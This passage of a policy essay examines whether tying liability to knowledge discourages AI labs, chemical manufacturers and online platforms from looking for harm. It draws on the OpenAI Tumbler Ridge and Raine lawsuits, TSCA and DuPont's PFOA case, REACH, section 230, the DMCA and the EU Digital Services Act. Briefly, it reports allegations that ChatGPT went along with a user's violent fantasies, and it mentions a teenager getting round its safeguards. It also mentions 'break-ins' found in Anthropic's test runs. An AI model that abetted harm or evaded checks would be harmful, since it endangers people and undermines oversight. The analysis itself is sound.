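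Privacy is a much weaker excuse for not knowing what business customers are building. A lab can ask them, and Clio shows that it can also sort API traffic by task without exposing anyone. Commercial pressure may not push labs to find out, because buyers ask about other things. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that developers selling mainly to businesses are considerably more transparent than the rest, but the gap is widest on how they made their models, where they average about five times as many points. An employer buying a hiring tool has good reason to ask where the training data came from, but less reason to want the lab to study its hiring.

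Colorado's exemption for components will reward this gap from January 2027. The gap existed well before the exemption, so the law can't have caused it, but it may help preserve it.

### The account that OpenAI banned

On 10 February 2026, Jesse Van Rootselaar, 18, killed her mother and younger half-brother at home in Tumbler Ridge, a small town in British Columbia. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school before killing herself. Later that month, Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported that OpenAI had banned her ChatGPT account in June 2025 without referring her to the police.

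OpenAI does not dispute this. O'Leary (2026), its vice-president of global policy, explained the sequence in a letter to Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon. An automated system detected the account. Human reviewers found that it broke the usage policy but decided not to call the police because they saw no "credible and imminent planning". Van Rootselaar then opened a second account. OpenAI has a system for catching banned users who return, but the company discovered this account only after her name became public.

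Seven families sued OpenAI in April. In September, thirty people who were at the school filed further suits (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*), and the government of British Columbia filed its own (TechSpot, 2026, *British Columbia sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*). The two sides disagree about most of what happened inside the company. The plaintiffs claim that about a dozen employees saw an imminent risk and suggested contacting Canadian police, according to Courthouse News.

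| Question | The plaintiffs allege | OpenAI replies |
|---|---|---|
| What did reviewers conclude in June 2025? | That she posed a credible threat of gun violence against real people | That the case did not meet the threshold for telling police |
| Who decided? | Leaders who overruled the safety team, with public relations in mind | Investigators and lawyers; the public relations chief had no part in it |
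| How did ChatGPT behave? | It went along with violent fantasies and helped her plan | It refused her more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times |

No court has yet decided which account is right, but the undisputed facts matter more to what labs choose to know. OpenAI scanned her conversations, found something, took limited action, and is now defending dozens of lawsuits in which the finding is central. If it had never scanned them, the plaintiffs could not have accused it of ignoring its own reviewers.

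The plaintiffs could still have sued if OpenAI had switched off the monitoring, because their lawyers also argue that ChatGPT was a defective product. That claim rests on how OpenAI built the chatbot. In one complaint quoted by Michigan Public (2026), the lawyers call the attack an "entirely foreseeable result of deliberate design choices". Florida, the first state to sue OpenAI, likewise bases its case on claims that the company failed to warn users and marketed ChatGPT as safe.

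Records can also help the defence. OpenAI could count 1,800 refusals only because it had kept the conversations. It cited that figure in December 2026 when it asked the court to dismiss the suits, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026), which relays a report by TechCrunch. But OpenAI could not control who else read the conversations. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reports that, days earlier, Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley had refused to keep the logs sealed, apart from passages on weapons and explosives. OpenAI had invoked Canadian privacy law and a US statute on stored communications. The judge found the privacy argument vague and held that OpenAI had not shown that the US statute applied to ChatGPT.

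Under a rule from a 1976 case, a psychotherapist in California may have to act when a patient threatens an identifiable person. OpenAI argues in its motion to dismiss that it owes no such duty, and this is the legal point that matters most for other labs. If the court agrees, a lab can monitor its users and stay silent without being liable for the silence, so monitoring adds little legal risk. If the court finds a duty because OpenAI's reviewers had seen the danger, a lab could reduce its legal risk by having fewer reviewers. The court could instead base the duty on what a reasonable lab would have noticed. Having fewer reviewers would then not protect a lab, but every chatbot company would in effect have to monitor private conversations.

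### What OpenAI changed afterwards

OpenAI's policy moved towards reporting more to the police. Its old standard was an "imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others", as quoted by the law professor Geist (2026) in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*. O'Leary wrote that the company had made its criteria more flexible some months earlier, to allow for users who never mention a target, a method or a time. O'Leary also wrote that the company would refer the June 2025 account to the police if it discovered it today. Global News asked exactly when the criteria had changed and got no answer. The date matters because a change made before the shooting can't have been a response to it.

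O'Leary also promised better detection of banned users who return, regular reviews of the automated filters' sensitivity, and a direct line to Canadian police. In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, apologised to the town for not alerting the police. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) then publicly described the process, from automated flags to trained reviewers to deeper investigation of the most serious cases.

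Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports that OpenAI disclosed the figure on 30 October and promised a safety report every six months, starting in early 2027. Rijo points out that OpenAI gave no earlier figure for comparison, no breakdown by country and no count of how many referrals led to charges. Without an earlier figure, readers can't tell whether OpenAI has become more vigilant. Going by its figures for the first half of the year, OpenAI sends roughly 300 times as many reports about child abuse material in a quarter. The law requires those reports, and images are easier to recognise than intentions.

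Canada's government also wanted OpenAI to review past cases. Solomon said the company would re-examine those it had already flagged and send any that met the new standard to the police. OpenAI did not confirm this to BetaKit for *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, but The Logic's *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* reports that Altman had told the minister such reviews were under way. A demand like this can only affect a company that keeps its old flags, because one that deleted them or never raised any would have nothing to re-examine.

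Reporting more users to the police is not clearly better. One of the two cases that OpenAI cited as a success concerned a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing plans to kill his son. According to Rijo, the farmer spent 54 days in custody and denies guilt, and his lawyer complains that OpenAI gave investigators his messages but not ChatGPT's replies. Geist argues that Canada should ask AI companies for more transparency instead of more reports to the police. Transparency would at least let outsiders judge the threshold for reporting, which OpenAI now sets, applies and describes by itself. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, told Bond that the only people examining these safety systems are "the same people who make money from it".

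### Flags as evidence

An earlier case had already shown how a safety filter's flags can support a plaintiff's case. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI in San Francisco that August, alleging that its moderation system had flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 23 of them with more than 90% confidence, and that nothing had ended the conversations or alerted anyone.

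OpenAI denied responsibility in November 2025, saying that ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times and that he had bypassed its safeguards in breach of its terms of use. By then, OpenAI had introduced parental controls, under which it may notify parents if its systems and reviewers detect signs of acute distress in a teenager. OpenAI's *Update on mental health-related work* says that a court has combined a number of such cases into one California proceeding and that lawyers plan to file more.

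In October 2025, two months after the Raine suit, OpenAI published an estimate that is hard to reconcile with strategic ignorance. It estimated that 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week have conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was around 1.2 million people. Any plaintiff can now quote the figure to show that OpenAI knows the scale of the problem. The lawsuit had already made the problem impossible to ignore, so OpenAI may have decided it was safer to be seen measuring it, but it was free to keep the estimate private.

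Regulators are now asking for records as well. In September 2025 the FTC, the US consumer protection agency, ordered seven chatbot companies to explain, among other things, how they monitor and enforce compliance with their own rules. In June 2026 several US states subpoenaed OpenAI over the safety of its users (Condon, *OpenAI hit with multistate probe into possible user harm*, 2026). In October 2026 the FTC confirmed that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

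These two kinds of request affect the incentive differently. A demand for incident records burdens a company in proportion to how many incidents it has written up, while a question about how it monitors users is embarrassing if it doesn't monitor them. A company that has told the public it watches for abuse also takes a legal risk if it stops, because the FTC can treat a false statement about safety as deception. Labs often advertise their monitoring, so they have made it harder for themselves to stop.

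### A customer that objected to the limits

Both lawsuits concern ChatGPT, which OpenAI both develops and runs. Anthropic's 2026 dispute with the Pentagon, by contrast, involved a chain of companies. Anthropic had won a military contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, and the armed forces also used Claude through Palantir, a software company. The Pentagon wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons.

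In February 2026 Axios quoted an unnamed official as saying that Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the military had used Claude in the raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with its partners beyond routine technical matters. At the end of that month, with the two limits still in place, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain. Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in San Francisco blocked the measures while the case continued. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a parallel designation.

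The quarrel was much more about what the customer might do than about what the lab might know. But the alleged question to Palantir became part of the case against Anthropic. A lab two links away from the user would have to ask the same question, since it can't see classified work for itself. Asking could lose it the customer, so the testing condition should include that risk in *c*, the cost of finding out, along with the engineers' time.

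Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon. The company said it would run its models only in the cloud, with its own safety filters and its own security-cleared staff involved. If the arrangement works as OpenAI described it, the Pentagon rejected one lab's limits but still accepted a good deal of supervision from another. Few customers can retaliate as the US government can. A retailer that disliked being asked about its hiring would just buy from another provider.

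### Have labs started to look less?

There is no public evidence that a lab has cut back its monitoring because of a lawsuit, a subpoena or an angry customer. The available evidence suggests that OpenAI monitors more than it used to. It has loosened its criteria for calling the police, promised to catch more returning users and published estimates that it could have withheld. Nearly all of this evidence comes from OpenAI's own statements, made while ministers were threatening to regulate it and families were suing it. Outsiders could not see a subtler change, such as a lab making a filter slightly less sensitive.

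We don't know whether labs now write less down. The claim in the Tumbler Ridge complaints that looks worst for OpenAI is that its own staff urged it to contact the police, and a cautious lawyer might well advise reviewers to raise such concerns by telephone next time. No leaked memo or court filing so far shows that any lab has given that advice. The little public information about stored data suggests that records are being kept. Anthropic's privacy terms allow it to keep a conversation for up to two years if its filters flag it, and the filters' scores for up to seven years.

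Tumbler Ridge and Raine test what happens when a lab can be blamed for what it knew, but they show little about the effect of splitting duties, because OpenAI did not share its duties with a deployer in either case. Both also involve deaths, which draw the attention of reporters, ministers and grieving families whether or not the company kept records. By contrast, a job applicant whom a model has wrongly marked down gets a rejection email and has no reason to suspect the lab. If labs avoid knowledge of harm, they are more likely to do so in cases like this. Nobody has yet sued over what a lab's own filters detected in such a case, and no lab appears to have published a count of them.

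## What did chemicals law do to what manufacturers tested?

Laws that tie an AI lab's duties to what it knows are too new to have much of a record, but American chemical manufacturers have worked under a similar law, the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976 (TSCA), since 1977. TSCA required them to report evidence that a chemical was dangerous but generally did not require them to look for it. Economic models predict that this combination discourages testing. TSCA's history is an imperfect test of that prediction because the law covered every American manufacturer, which leaves no unaffected group for comparison.

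### A duty to report, but not to test

Section 8(e) of the Act requires a company that makes, imports, processes or distributes a chemical to inform the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) immediately if it "obtains information which reasonably supports the conclusion" that the chemical poses a substantial risk to health or the environment. The evidence need not be conclusive. EPA's *Registration and Agreement for TSCA Section 8(e) Compliance Audit Program* (1991) gives a significant increase in tumours in an animal study as an example of what companies should consider reporting at once. But a company that never ran the study has no result to report.

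EPA could order tests under section 4 only after finding that existing data were insufficient, and that the chemical either might pose an unreasonable risk or was reaching people or the environment in large quantities. Roe, Pease and colleagues (1997), in *Toxic Ignorance*, a study for the Environmental Defense Fund, call this a Catch-22, because EPA needed data on a chemical to justify requiring more. They counted 263 chemicals that had been subject to any kind of testing action in the Act's first 20 years. GAO's *Chemical Regulation* (2006), testimony from Congress's audit office, reports that EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals already in commerce when its reviews began in 1979.

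A company had to notify EPA 90 days before manufacturing a new chemical, but the notice did not have to include toxicity data, and over half of these notices had none.

### How much was missing

Three studies measured gaps in public information about high-volume chemicals, which are made or imported in quantities above a million pounds a year. The National Academies published the first in 1984. Roe and colleagues repeated it in 1997, and EPA made its own count in 1998, which Applegate and Baer summarise in *Strategies for Closing the Chemical Data Gap*.

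| Study | Chemicals examined | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| National Academies, 1984 | A sample of high-volume chemicals | 78% lacked even minimal toxicity information |
| Roe and colleagues, 1997 | 100 high-volume chemicals that regulators had already singled out | 71% lacked the basic health tests |
| EPA, 1998 | About 2,800 high-volume chemicals | 43% had no toxicity information, and 7% had a full basic set |

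The figures can't show a trend, because each study used its own sample and its own definition of enough data. Roe and colleagues looked only at tests for effects on human health, and their sample favoured chemicals that had already raised concern. They still found no significant improvement over 13 years.

A test that is missing from the public record may exist in a company's files. Roe and colleagues asked Dow and DuPont to check the results for 17 of the companies' own chemicals. The companies agreed with the overall verdict on 15. Dow disputed the verdict on one chemical because it held private studies, and DuPont disputed another because the researchers had missed a published study. The sample is small, but it suggests that companies mostly had not run the basic tests, rather than that they had run them and kept the results private.

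More than 90% of the sampled chemicals had a test for acute toxicity, usually whether a single dose kills an animal. But 63% had no published cancer test, and 67% had no published test for damage to the nervous system. Cost could explain this pattern, because acute tests are quick and cheap. Liability could explain it too. A worker who is poisoned immediately can easily identify the cause, but one who develops cancer 20 years later has to prove the cause in court, and a manufacturer that has run no cancer study has produced no evidence to help.

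The data gap existed before the Act and, as Applegate and Baer point out, was one of the reasons Congress passed it. The studies show that requiring manufacturers to report for two decades, while giving regulators little power to order tests, did not close the gap.

### Ten thousand studies in the files

Companies had more worrying results than they had reported. After several enforcement cases in which companies had discounted serious findings, EPA wanted the industry to search its archives. Some companies replied that the penalties discouraged them from auditing old studies. The maximum penalty was $25,000 a day, so failing to report a study for a year could in theory cost about $9 million, and a company could avoid discovering that it owed the money by not reviewing its old studies.

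In February 1991 EPA offered lower penalties to companies that agreed to review their files for unreported studies. A company would pay $15,000 for each unreported study of effects in humans and $6,000 for any other, up to a total of $1 million. In return, EPA would drop its other claims over those studies. A company with only animal studies to report would reach the limit at its 167th and pay nothing for any beyond that.

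According to EPA's *Supporting Statement for a Request for OMB Review*, 123 companies joined the programme and sent in about 10,500 submissions. That was more than half of the 19,250 that EPA received between 1977 and November 2013.

This is the best evidence from chemicals that companies respond to what knowledge will cost them. The studies and the legal duty to report them already existed, but disclosing them now cost less. EPA also threatened to pursue companies that stayed out, so fear of enforcement played a part too. The 10,500 submissions did not necessarily all reveal concealed dangers, because companies disagreed with EPA about what was reportable, and a company that had reached the penalty limit had good reason to send in doubtful cases too.

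The programme also complicates the argument. Companies avoided searching the studies they already had, but they had paid for those studies without any general duty to test.

### What DuPont knew about PFOA

DuPont had used PFOA, a synthetic chemical, to make Teflon products at its Washington Works plant in West Virginia since 1951. In 1981 it obtained blood results from pregnant workers and their babies showing that PFOA passes from mother to fetus. By 1987 it also knew that tap water in nearby homes contained more PFOA than its own guideline allowed. EPA learned of both in March 2001, when Robert Bilott, a lawyer suing DuPont for local residents, sent it documents he had obtained in the lawsuit.

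In December 2005 DuPont agreed to pay a $10.25 million penalty and spend $6.25 million on environmental projects. The Los Angeles Times' *DuPont Settles Charges That It Hid Toxic Risk Data* reports that the company did not admit liability. EPA (2005) called the penalty the largest of its kind it had ever obtained.

The settlement was still far below what the law allowed in theory. According to a memo on the settlement that EPA (2013) put online, nearly 20 years of daily penalties for the placenta findings alone would have come to $183.8 million. But EPA doubted it could win that much. If a judge decided that the silence had not directly disrupted EPA's work, the agency's own policy would have cut the figure to $6.1 million. If the judge counted only the last five years, the maximum would have been $16.6 million.

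The audit programme had weakened EPA's case against DuPont over drinking water. DuPont had taken part in the programme and claimed that EPA had waived enforcement for all reports of environmental contamination. After five years of notices, letters and amendments, the judge said she was having "great difficulty making sense" of the documents. EPA accepted that it might recover nothing for the drinking water violation.

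DuPont had drawn the blood and sampled the water, so its conduct was not strategic ignorance. The case is still relevant because seven of the eight alleged violations behind the penalties were under section 8(e), and each concerned information DuPont had obtained. If DuPont had never studied its pregnant workers, it would not have broken any rule by lacking that information, and the residents' lawyer would have had one less document to use as evidence.

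A second settlement followed in 2010. According to the Center for Public Integrity, DuPont had told EPA in 2006 about 176 unreported toxicity studies on rats, and EPA decided that 57 of them should have been reported. DuPont paid $3.3 million, or about $58,000 for each of the 57, nearly ten times the penalty per animal study under the audit programme.

EPA's memo describes a significant increase in reports after the agency filed its first complaint against DuPont in 2004. EPA's *Supporting Statement for an Information Collection Request (ICR)* puts the total at 25,222 by mid-December 2025. That works out at nearly 500 a year since late 2013, roughly twice the earlier average if you exclude the audit programme. If penalties for concealment had frightened companies out of testing, the number of reports should eventually have fallen. Better compliance could hide a fall in testing, and some of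 the newer results may come from tests that companies ran to satisfy European law. Even so, the figures don't support the fear that punishing concealment makes companies stop testing.

### Was it the law, the cost or the regulator?

Wagner's *Commons Ignorance* (2004) makes the best-known case that environmental law keeps companies ignorant. Companies tend to stay silent about harm they may be causing. Wagner argues that the law fails to counteract this because it doesn't require companies to assess the harm and penalises those that do by regulating them further.

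Two comparisons support this view. The National Academies examined seven groups of substances and found that medicines, which need a regulator's approval before sale, were the best tested and industrial chemicals the worst. Roe and colleagues point out that European countries already required a defined set of test results for every new chemical at a time when over half of American notices contained none. Makers of new chemicals could evidently afford some tests when the law required them for sale.

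The second half of Wagner's argument, about penalties, is harder to support from TSCA alone. In the Act's first 20 years, EPA used its main restriction power on only five chemicals or groups of chemicals. A company that found a problem therefore had little reason to expect a ban under TSCA. It had more reason to fear lawsuits, bad publicity and controls under other environmental laws, which Wagner's argument also covers.

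Cost is the obvious rival explanation. When the industry agreed in 1998 to test about 2,800 high-volume chemicals voluntarily, it expected to spend $500 million to $700 million, or an average of $180,000 to $250,000 per chemical, according to the Environmental Defense Fund's *Industry to Test 2,800 Major Chemicals for Health, Environmental Effects*. For a product that had just reached a million pounds a year, that would be 18 to 25 cents per pound of one year's output, and a small company might well hesitate to spend that much. EPA says that nearly all section 8(e) reports come from large and medium-sized companies, mainly because larger companies can afford toxicity tests.

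But cost doesn't explain why large companies had left so many of their biggest products untested, or why some changed their minds as soon as they were asked. In 1997 the Environmental Defense Fund invited the heads of the 100 largest chemical manufacturers to complete the basic tests by 2000. Four months later it ran a newspaper advertisement naming the companies that had answered. Environmental Defense Fund's *Eleven Major Chemical Makers Agree to Health Tests; Some Refuse* (1997) reports that eleven agreed and six expressly declined. In terms of the testing condition, the tests had been worth too little to these companies to justify even a moderate cost, and publicity raised their value.

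The voluntary programme that followed produced data, but the Environmental Defense Fund's *High Hopes, Low Marks* reports that it was still unfinished more than two and a half years after its 2004 deadline. Because the programme was voluntary, EPA did not have to make the findings that section 4 required, but the agency also had little means of making a slow company finish.

EPA's own performance is the other rival explanation. Roe and colleagues mainly blame the design of the Act, but they also describe the agency as slow to use the powers it had. It was sometimes slow to use the information it received, too. The Intercept (2021) found that EPA had received at least 1,240 substantial-risk reports since January 2019 and posted one of them on its public website. In October 2025, EPA (2025) announced that it had cleared a backlog of over 3,000 reports. Weak enforcement probably made the reporting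 duty less useful to the public, but it probably also gave companies less reason to avoid the duty, because they have less to fear from a report that goes unread.

These explanations can all be true at once. The absence of a duty to test explains the most, because without that duty, any other reason not to test was enough.

### No data, no market

The EU's REACH regulation, which came into force in 2007, makes information a condition of sale under an article headed "No data, no market". A company that makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it with the European Chemicals Agency and submit safety data, with more required at 10, 100 and 1,000 tonnes. A company can hardly avoid knowing whether it has reached these thresholds, as with the computing-power thresholds in AI law. Companies that register the same substance must also share data from animal tests and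 divide the cost, so none can avoid paying by waiting for a rival to do the tests.

REACH also deals with a manufacturer's ignorance of what customers do with its product. Under Article 37, information about a use can travel up the chain in four steps:

1. A downstream user, such as a factory that puts a solvent into paint, may tell its supplier in writing how it uses the substance.
2. If the substance needs a safety assessment, which generally means the supplier registered at least 10 tonnes a year, the supplier must assess that use. It has a month, or until the next delivery if that is later.
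3. The supplier either supports the use and passes on the conditions for doing it safely, or advises against it to protect health or the environment. If it advises against the use, it must give written reasons to the customer and the agency.
4. A customer that goes ahead anyway, or works outside the supplier's conditions, must generally assess the risk itself and report the use to the agency.

A customer that wants to keep its process secret can do its own assessment instead of telling the supplier how it uses the chemical. But a supplier that receives a request under Article 37 has to study the use before advising against it, and can advise against it only for safety reasons. A lab that disclaims high-risk uses under the AI Act faces neither requirement.

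In practice, REACH is more reliable at making companies submit a dossier than at ensuring the data in it are good. The agency checks every registration for completeness but examines the quality of only a fraction. When it has looked closely at dossiers it had reason to doubt, most have lacked important information. Companies often argue that existing tests on a similar substance are enough. This can be a legitimate way to spare animals, but the agency frequently finds the argument poorly supported. In 2020 the European Commission promised to revise REACH, and one idea under discussion was to let the agency revoke the registrations of companies that don't fix their dossiers. The Commission's internal review board rejected the analysis supporting the revision in 2025, and the Commission had still made no formal proposal at the start of 2026.

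In 2016, Congress amended TSCA to let EPA order the tests it needs to evaluate a chemical without first showing that the chemical may be dangerous. EPA must also now reach a decision on every new chemical. EPA's *Statistics for the New Chemicals Program under TSCA* says that before the amendment it did so for about 20% and dropped the other 80% from review, which let them go to market. If EPA has too little information to judge a new chemical, it must impose whatever limits are needed to guard against unreasonable risk. A manufacturer can therefore be worse off for lacking data, as a lab is when it must apply safeguards to a model whose dangers it can't rule out. But Congress did not adopt a minimum set of tests for all chemicals, and section 8(e) still applies only to information that a company has obtained.

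### How far chemicals resemble AI models

The closest match to the original TSCA is Colorado's new AI law, which requires developers to pass on a tool's "known" limitations but doesn't require them to test for any. The record in chemicals suggests that developers will obey such a rule and still leave large gaps in testing. Anthropic searched its old test runs for break-ins, as EPA's audit programme had asked chemical companies to search their archives. Anthropic might have been slower to start if each break-in it found had carried a daily penalty backdated to when it happened.

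Chemicals law is a weaker guide to what a regulator could demand of AI labs. A molecule doesn't change, so a rat study from 1981 still describes the substance on sale today, whereas a lab may replace its model within months and customers can alter it by fine-tuning. REACH came into force in 2007 and gave companies until 2018 to register the last of the chemicals already on the market. Labs would release many generations of AI models in that time.

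Chemical regulators also had an agreed list of tests. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, had settled on a minimum set in 1990 with the industry's help. When Dow and DuPont checked the work of Roe and colleagues, they agreed with 99 of 108 scores. AI has no agreed tests for most dangers, and OpenAI could not reliably measure the long-range autonomy on which one of its safeguards depended. Some AI tests, such as the one with invented CVs, would suit a compulsory list.

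Chemical tests can also fail. As part of its 2005 settlement, DuPont agreed to pay for research into whether nine of its products break down into PFOA. EPA's *E.I. DuPont de Nemours and Company and The Chemours Company PFOA Settlements* reports that an independent laboratory tried several times to characterise the chemicals and failed. In 2013 the remaining $1.5 million was spent on instruments for two universities.

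Chemical companies also mostly lacked the commercial reason to test that AI labs have, because customers don't buy solvents for their cancer data. TSCA is therefore a poor guide to whether labs will test for abilities that customers want, including some dangerous ones such as finding flaws in software. It is a better guide to whether labs will test for harms to people who aren't customers, such as applicants whom a hiring tool wrongly rejects.

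## What did platform law do to what platforms looked for?

An online platform already stores much of the evidence about harm on its service and only has to look at it, whereas a chemical company has to pay for a study to find out whether a solvent causes cancer. In the 1990s two American libel cases made it legally risky for platforms to look, and lawmakers in the US and Europe have since tried several ways to remove that risk.

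### The service that moderated its users' posts

In *Cubby v. CompuServe* (1991), the makers of an electronic gossip service sued CompuServe, an early online service, over remarks in a rival newsletter that CompuServe carried. CompuServe did not review the newsletter before it appeared. A federal court in New York ruled for CompuServe, treating it like a bookshop, which is liable for a defamatory book only if it knew or had reason to know what the book said.

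Its competitor Prodigy, which marketed itself to families, had content guidelines, software that screened messages for offensive words, and board leaders who could delete posts. In October 1994 an unidentified user of its finance board accused the brokerage Stratton Oakmont of fraud. In *Stratton Oakmont v. Prodigy* (1995), a New York trial court held that Prodigy's moderation made it a publisher, as responsible for the post as a newspaper is for a letter it prints. After the two rulings, a service that removed some bad posts risked liability for all those it missed.

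Congress responded in 1996 with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided, and separately protects good-faith decisions to remove objectionable material. A service like Prodigy could now delete some posts without being treated as the publisher of the rest.

In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court ruled that this immunity applies even after a victim complains. An anonymous user had posted advertisements for offensive T-shirts about the Oklahoma City bombing and listed Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran told AOL and later sued it for acting too slowly. The court reasoned that if notice triggered liability, a service that investigated its users' posts would only find more posts it could be liable for.

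In the testing condition, section 230 reduces *s*, the company's share of the harm, to zero whether or not it looks. Searching for abuse doesn't add to a platform's liability, but the platform has no legal reason to search either. It will search only as much as users, advertisers or its own staff want it to. Most large platforms moderate a great deal because of that pressure. Matthew Herrick's lawsuit against the dating app Grindr shows what can happen when the pressure is too weak. He alleged that a former boyfriend had used fake profiles to send more than 1,000 men to his home and workplace, and that Grindr had done nothing effective about some 100 complaints. In 2019 a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of his case, mainly because of section 230.

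### Knowing about piracy without knowing about a clip

Section 230 does not cover copyright. Section 512 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, passed in 1998, protects a company that hosts users' uploads, provided that it meets several conditions. It loses the protection if it leaves material up despite having either of two kinds of knowledge:

- actual knowledge that the material infringes copyright; or
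- "red flag" knowledge, meaning awareness of facts that make the infringement apparent.

The host must also take material down when a copyright owner sends a valid notice. But section 512 expressly lets a host keep its protection without monitoring its service or looking for infringement, even though it must act on infringement it knows about.

Viacom, the owner of MTV and Comedy Central, challenged YouTube's use of that permission in 2007, when it sued for $1 billion over clips that eventually numbered about 79,000. YouTube clearly knew about piracy in general, since its employees had estimated that 75% to 80% of its streams contained copyrighted material. Viacom also had evidence that YouTube had chosen to know less. In 2005 YouTube briefly let users flag videos as copyrighted, but Chad Hurley, one of its founders, asked colleagues to remove the option because YouTube might be liable if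 it left flagged videos up.

In 2012 the federal appeals court in New York held that general knowledge of piracy is not enough under section 512. A host has actual knowledge if it knew that a specific clip was infringing, and red-flag knowledge if it knew facts that would have made this obvious to a reasonable person. The court accepted that wilful blindness can also count as knowledge, but a host is not wilfully blind merely because it doesn't monitor.

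Some emails suggested that YouTube's founders had discussed particular clips, so the appeals court sent the case back. The trial judge ruled for YouTube again in 2013 because Viacom could not show which of its clips YouTube had known about. The companies settled in 2014.

The ruling makes broad research fairly safe. YouTube kept its protection despite its estimates, so a host can measure how much piracy there is and stop before identifying specific clips. A lab under the same rule could estimate what share of its API traffic is used to rank job applicants. It would take on a duty only if it found out which customers were doing this, so the rule discourages it from finding out.

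YouTube later searched for infringement anyway. In 2007 it launched Content ID, software that compares uploads with files from copyright owners. An owner can block a matching video or take a share of its advertising revenue, so both the owner and YouTube can make money when the software finds a match.

### The Supreme Court moves from knowledge to intent

In March 2026 the US Supreme Court made knowledge matter much less in copyright cases about other people's infringement. Sony and other music companies had sued the internet provider Cox, relying on more than 163,000 notices about customers pirating music. According to Harness IP's *The Supreme Court Narrows Contributory Copyright Liability for ISPs* (2026), the music companies argued that Cox kept repeat infringers for their subscription fees while cutting off customers who did not pay. A jury had awarded the companies $1 billion.

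The Supreme Court reversed. An internet provider is now liable for its customers' piracy only if it intended them to use its service to infringe, according to Jones Day's *ISPs Off the Hook* (2026). A plaintiff can prove this by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored its service to it. Crouch's *Knowledge Isn’t Enough* (2026) reports that seven justices joined this opinion, while Justices Sotomayor and Jackson agreed only with the result. Sotomayor would have kept the older test of whether a company materially contributed to the infringement (AIPLA, *Supreme Court Issues Unanimous Decision in Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music*, 2026).

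This part of copyright law has moved from the actual-knowledge row of the used-car example to the intent row. After the decision, Cox would gain nothing by refusing to read the notices, but it also has less reason to act on what they reveal. Morgan Lewis' *SCOTUS Limits Contributory Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) concludes that the ruling upends decades of lower-court decisions that based liability on knowledge. The ruling probably also makes section 512's safe harbour less valuable, because companies have less liability to escape. Hosts still have some reason to comply with section 512, since copyright owners can sue on other grounds, such as a host's financial interest in infringement it could have controlled.

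Knobbe Martens' *The Supreme Court Reins In ISP Copyright Liability* discusses how the decision could affect generative AI. A lab whose customers use its model to copy songs may escape liability for their copying, even if it knows about it. The decision would not help a lab found to have made the copies itself, for example in training the model. Direct infringement of a copyright or patent doesn't depend on knowledge or intent.

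### Europe protects searching and requires some of it

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, keeps a knowledge trigger for individual posts but makes the largest platforms study their services as a whole. Four of its articles matter most here:

- **Article 6:** A host is not liable for users' illegal content if it does not actually know about it, or removes it quickly once it does. In a claim for damages, awareness of facts that make the illegality apparent also counts.
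- **Article 7:** A host does not lose this protection solely because it searches for illegal content voluntarily, diligently and in good faith.
- **Article 8:** Governments may not impose a general duty to monitor users or actively look for illegal activity.
- **Article 34:** Platforms and search engines designated as very large, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the serious risks of their services every year. These include risks from their design and algorithms, and risks to children and to mental health.

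Article 7 prevents a repeat of *Stratton Oakmont*, but it protects only the search. If the search turns up an illegal post, the platform knows about it and has to act under Article 6. A platform that doesn't search usually has no such duty until someone sends it a notice.

Article 34 concerns the general knowledge that did not count against YouTube. A very large platform has to assess the risks of its whole service, so it can't excuse itself by saying it knew of no specific post. It must then reduce the risks it finds, pay for a yearly independent audit, and give approved outside researchers access to data. The European Commission can fine it up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

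| Rule | Does looking add legal risk? | Does the company have to look? |
|---|---|---|
| *Stratton Oakmont* | Yes, because moderating makes the service a publisher | No |
| Section 230 | No, as far as users' posts are concerned | No |
| Section 512 | Only if the host finds specific infringing material and leaves it up | No |
| *Cox* | Not from knowledge alone | No |
| Digital Services Act, Articles 6 to 8 | Only if the host finds specific illegal content and leaves it up | No |
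| Digital Services Act, Article 34 | It can, because the platform must reduce the risks it finds | Yes, if it is large enough |

### What Meta did with research on its own products

Section 230 gives US platforms immunity for users' posts, but it did not protect Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, from claims about its own conduct. NPR's *'Profits won.' The child safety trial against Meta kicks off* (2026) explains how four states avoided the law by suing over design instead of content. They accused Meta of building features to keep young users scrolling and of misleading the public about the risks. Meta's internal studies were central to their case. A platform could therefore search for bad posts fairly safely in the US, but studying what its own product did to people carried a real legal risk.

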